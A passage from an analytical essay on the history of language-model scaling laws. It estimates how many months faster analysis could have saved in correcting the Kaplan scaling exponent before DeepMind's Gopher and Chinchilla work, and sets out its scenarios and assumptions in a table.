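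A company in that position has little reason to suspect its recipe, because the waste shows up only in comparison with a model that nobody has trained. This explanation fits the evidence from every laboratory, whereas the shortages of chips and text each fit only some of them. It is weakest for DeepMind after Gopher, because the team could see the disappointing loss in its own plots. If that loss prompted the sweep, which seems plausible to me, then people looked again because a large model had, for the first time, fallen clearly short of its forecast.

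### How much time faster analysis could have saved

"Faster analysis" here means that somebody takes up the question as soon as the Kaplan law appears and chooses, designs and interprets experiments without delay, while training takes as long as it did. How much time this saves depends on what one accepts as a correction.

| Kind of correction | Earliest date | Months saved | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
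| New analysis of OpenAI's published numbers | None | 0 | The graphs lacked the losses needed to replace 0.73 |
| Exponent measured on small models | April to July 2020 | 20 to 23 | Three to six months of work, about 64 chips, and a team that finds all the main errors |
| Full-scale test, with text from November 2020 | February to June 2021 | 9 to 13 | Gopher and Chinchilla trained back to back, then up to four months of tests and writing |
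| Full-scale test, with text available at once | April to May 2020 | 22 to 23 | Only the 76 to 115 days of training remain |

My estimate for a result that other laboratories would have acted on is the third row, 9 to 13 months, or between a third and a half of the delay. It assumes that MassiveText would have taken just as long to assemble. If faster researchers could also have cleaned the text sooner, the estimate should be closer to the last row, but 22 months is a ceiling because it leaves no time for a failed run or a wrong turn.

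People are likely to argue about the second row. A believer in small experiments would say that 20 months could have been saved: if DeepMind had trusted such a result in the summer of 2020, it could have skipped Gopher and trained something like Chinchilla that winter. But a team running the same small experiment could easily have corrected only the batch size, stopped at an exponent of 0.72, and taken the result as one more confirmation of the Kaplan law. I find that objection fairly strong for a single team making a single attempt. It is weaker for several groups, since they would probably have made different choices about warmup and parameter counts, and their exponents would have differed.

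All four rows also rest on the assumption that somebody picks this question out of the many open in January 2020. Working faster makes that more likely only indirectly, by making it practical to check results that nobody has a particular reason to doubt.
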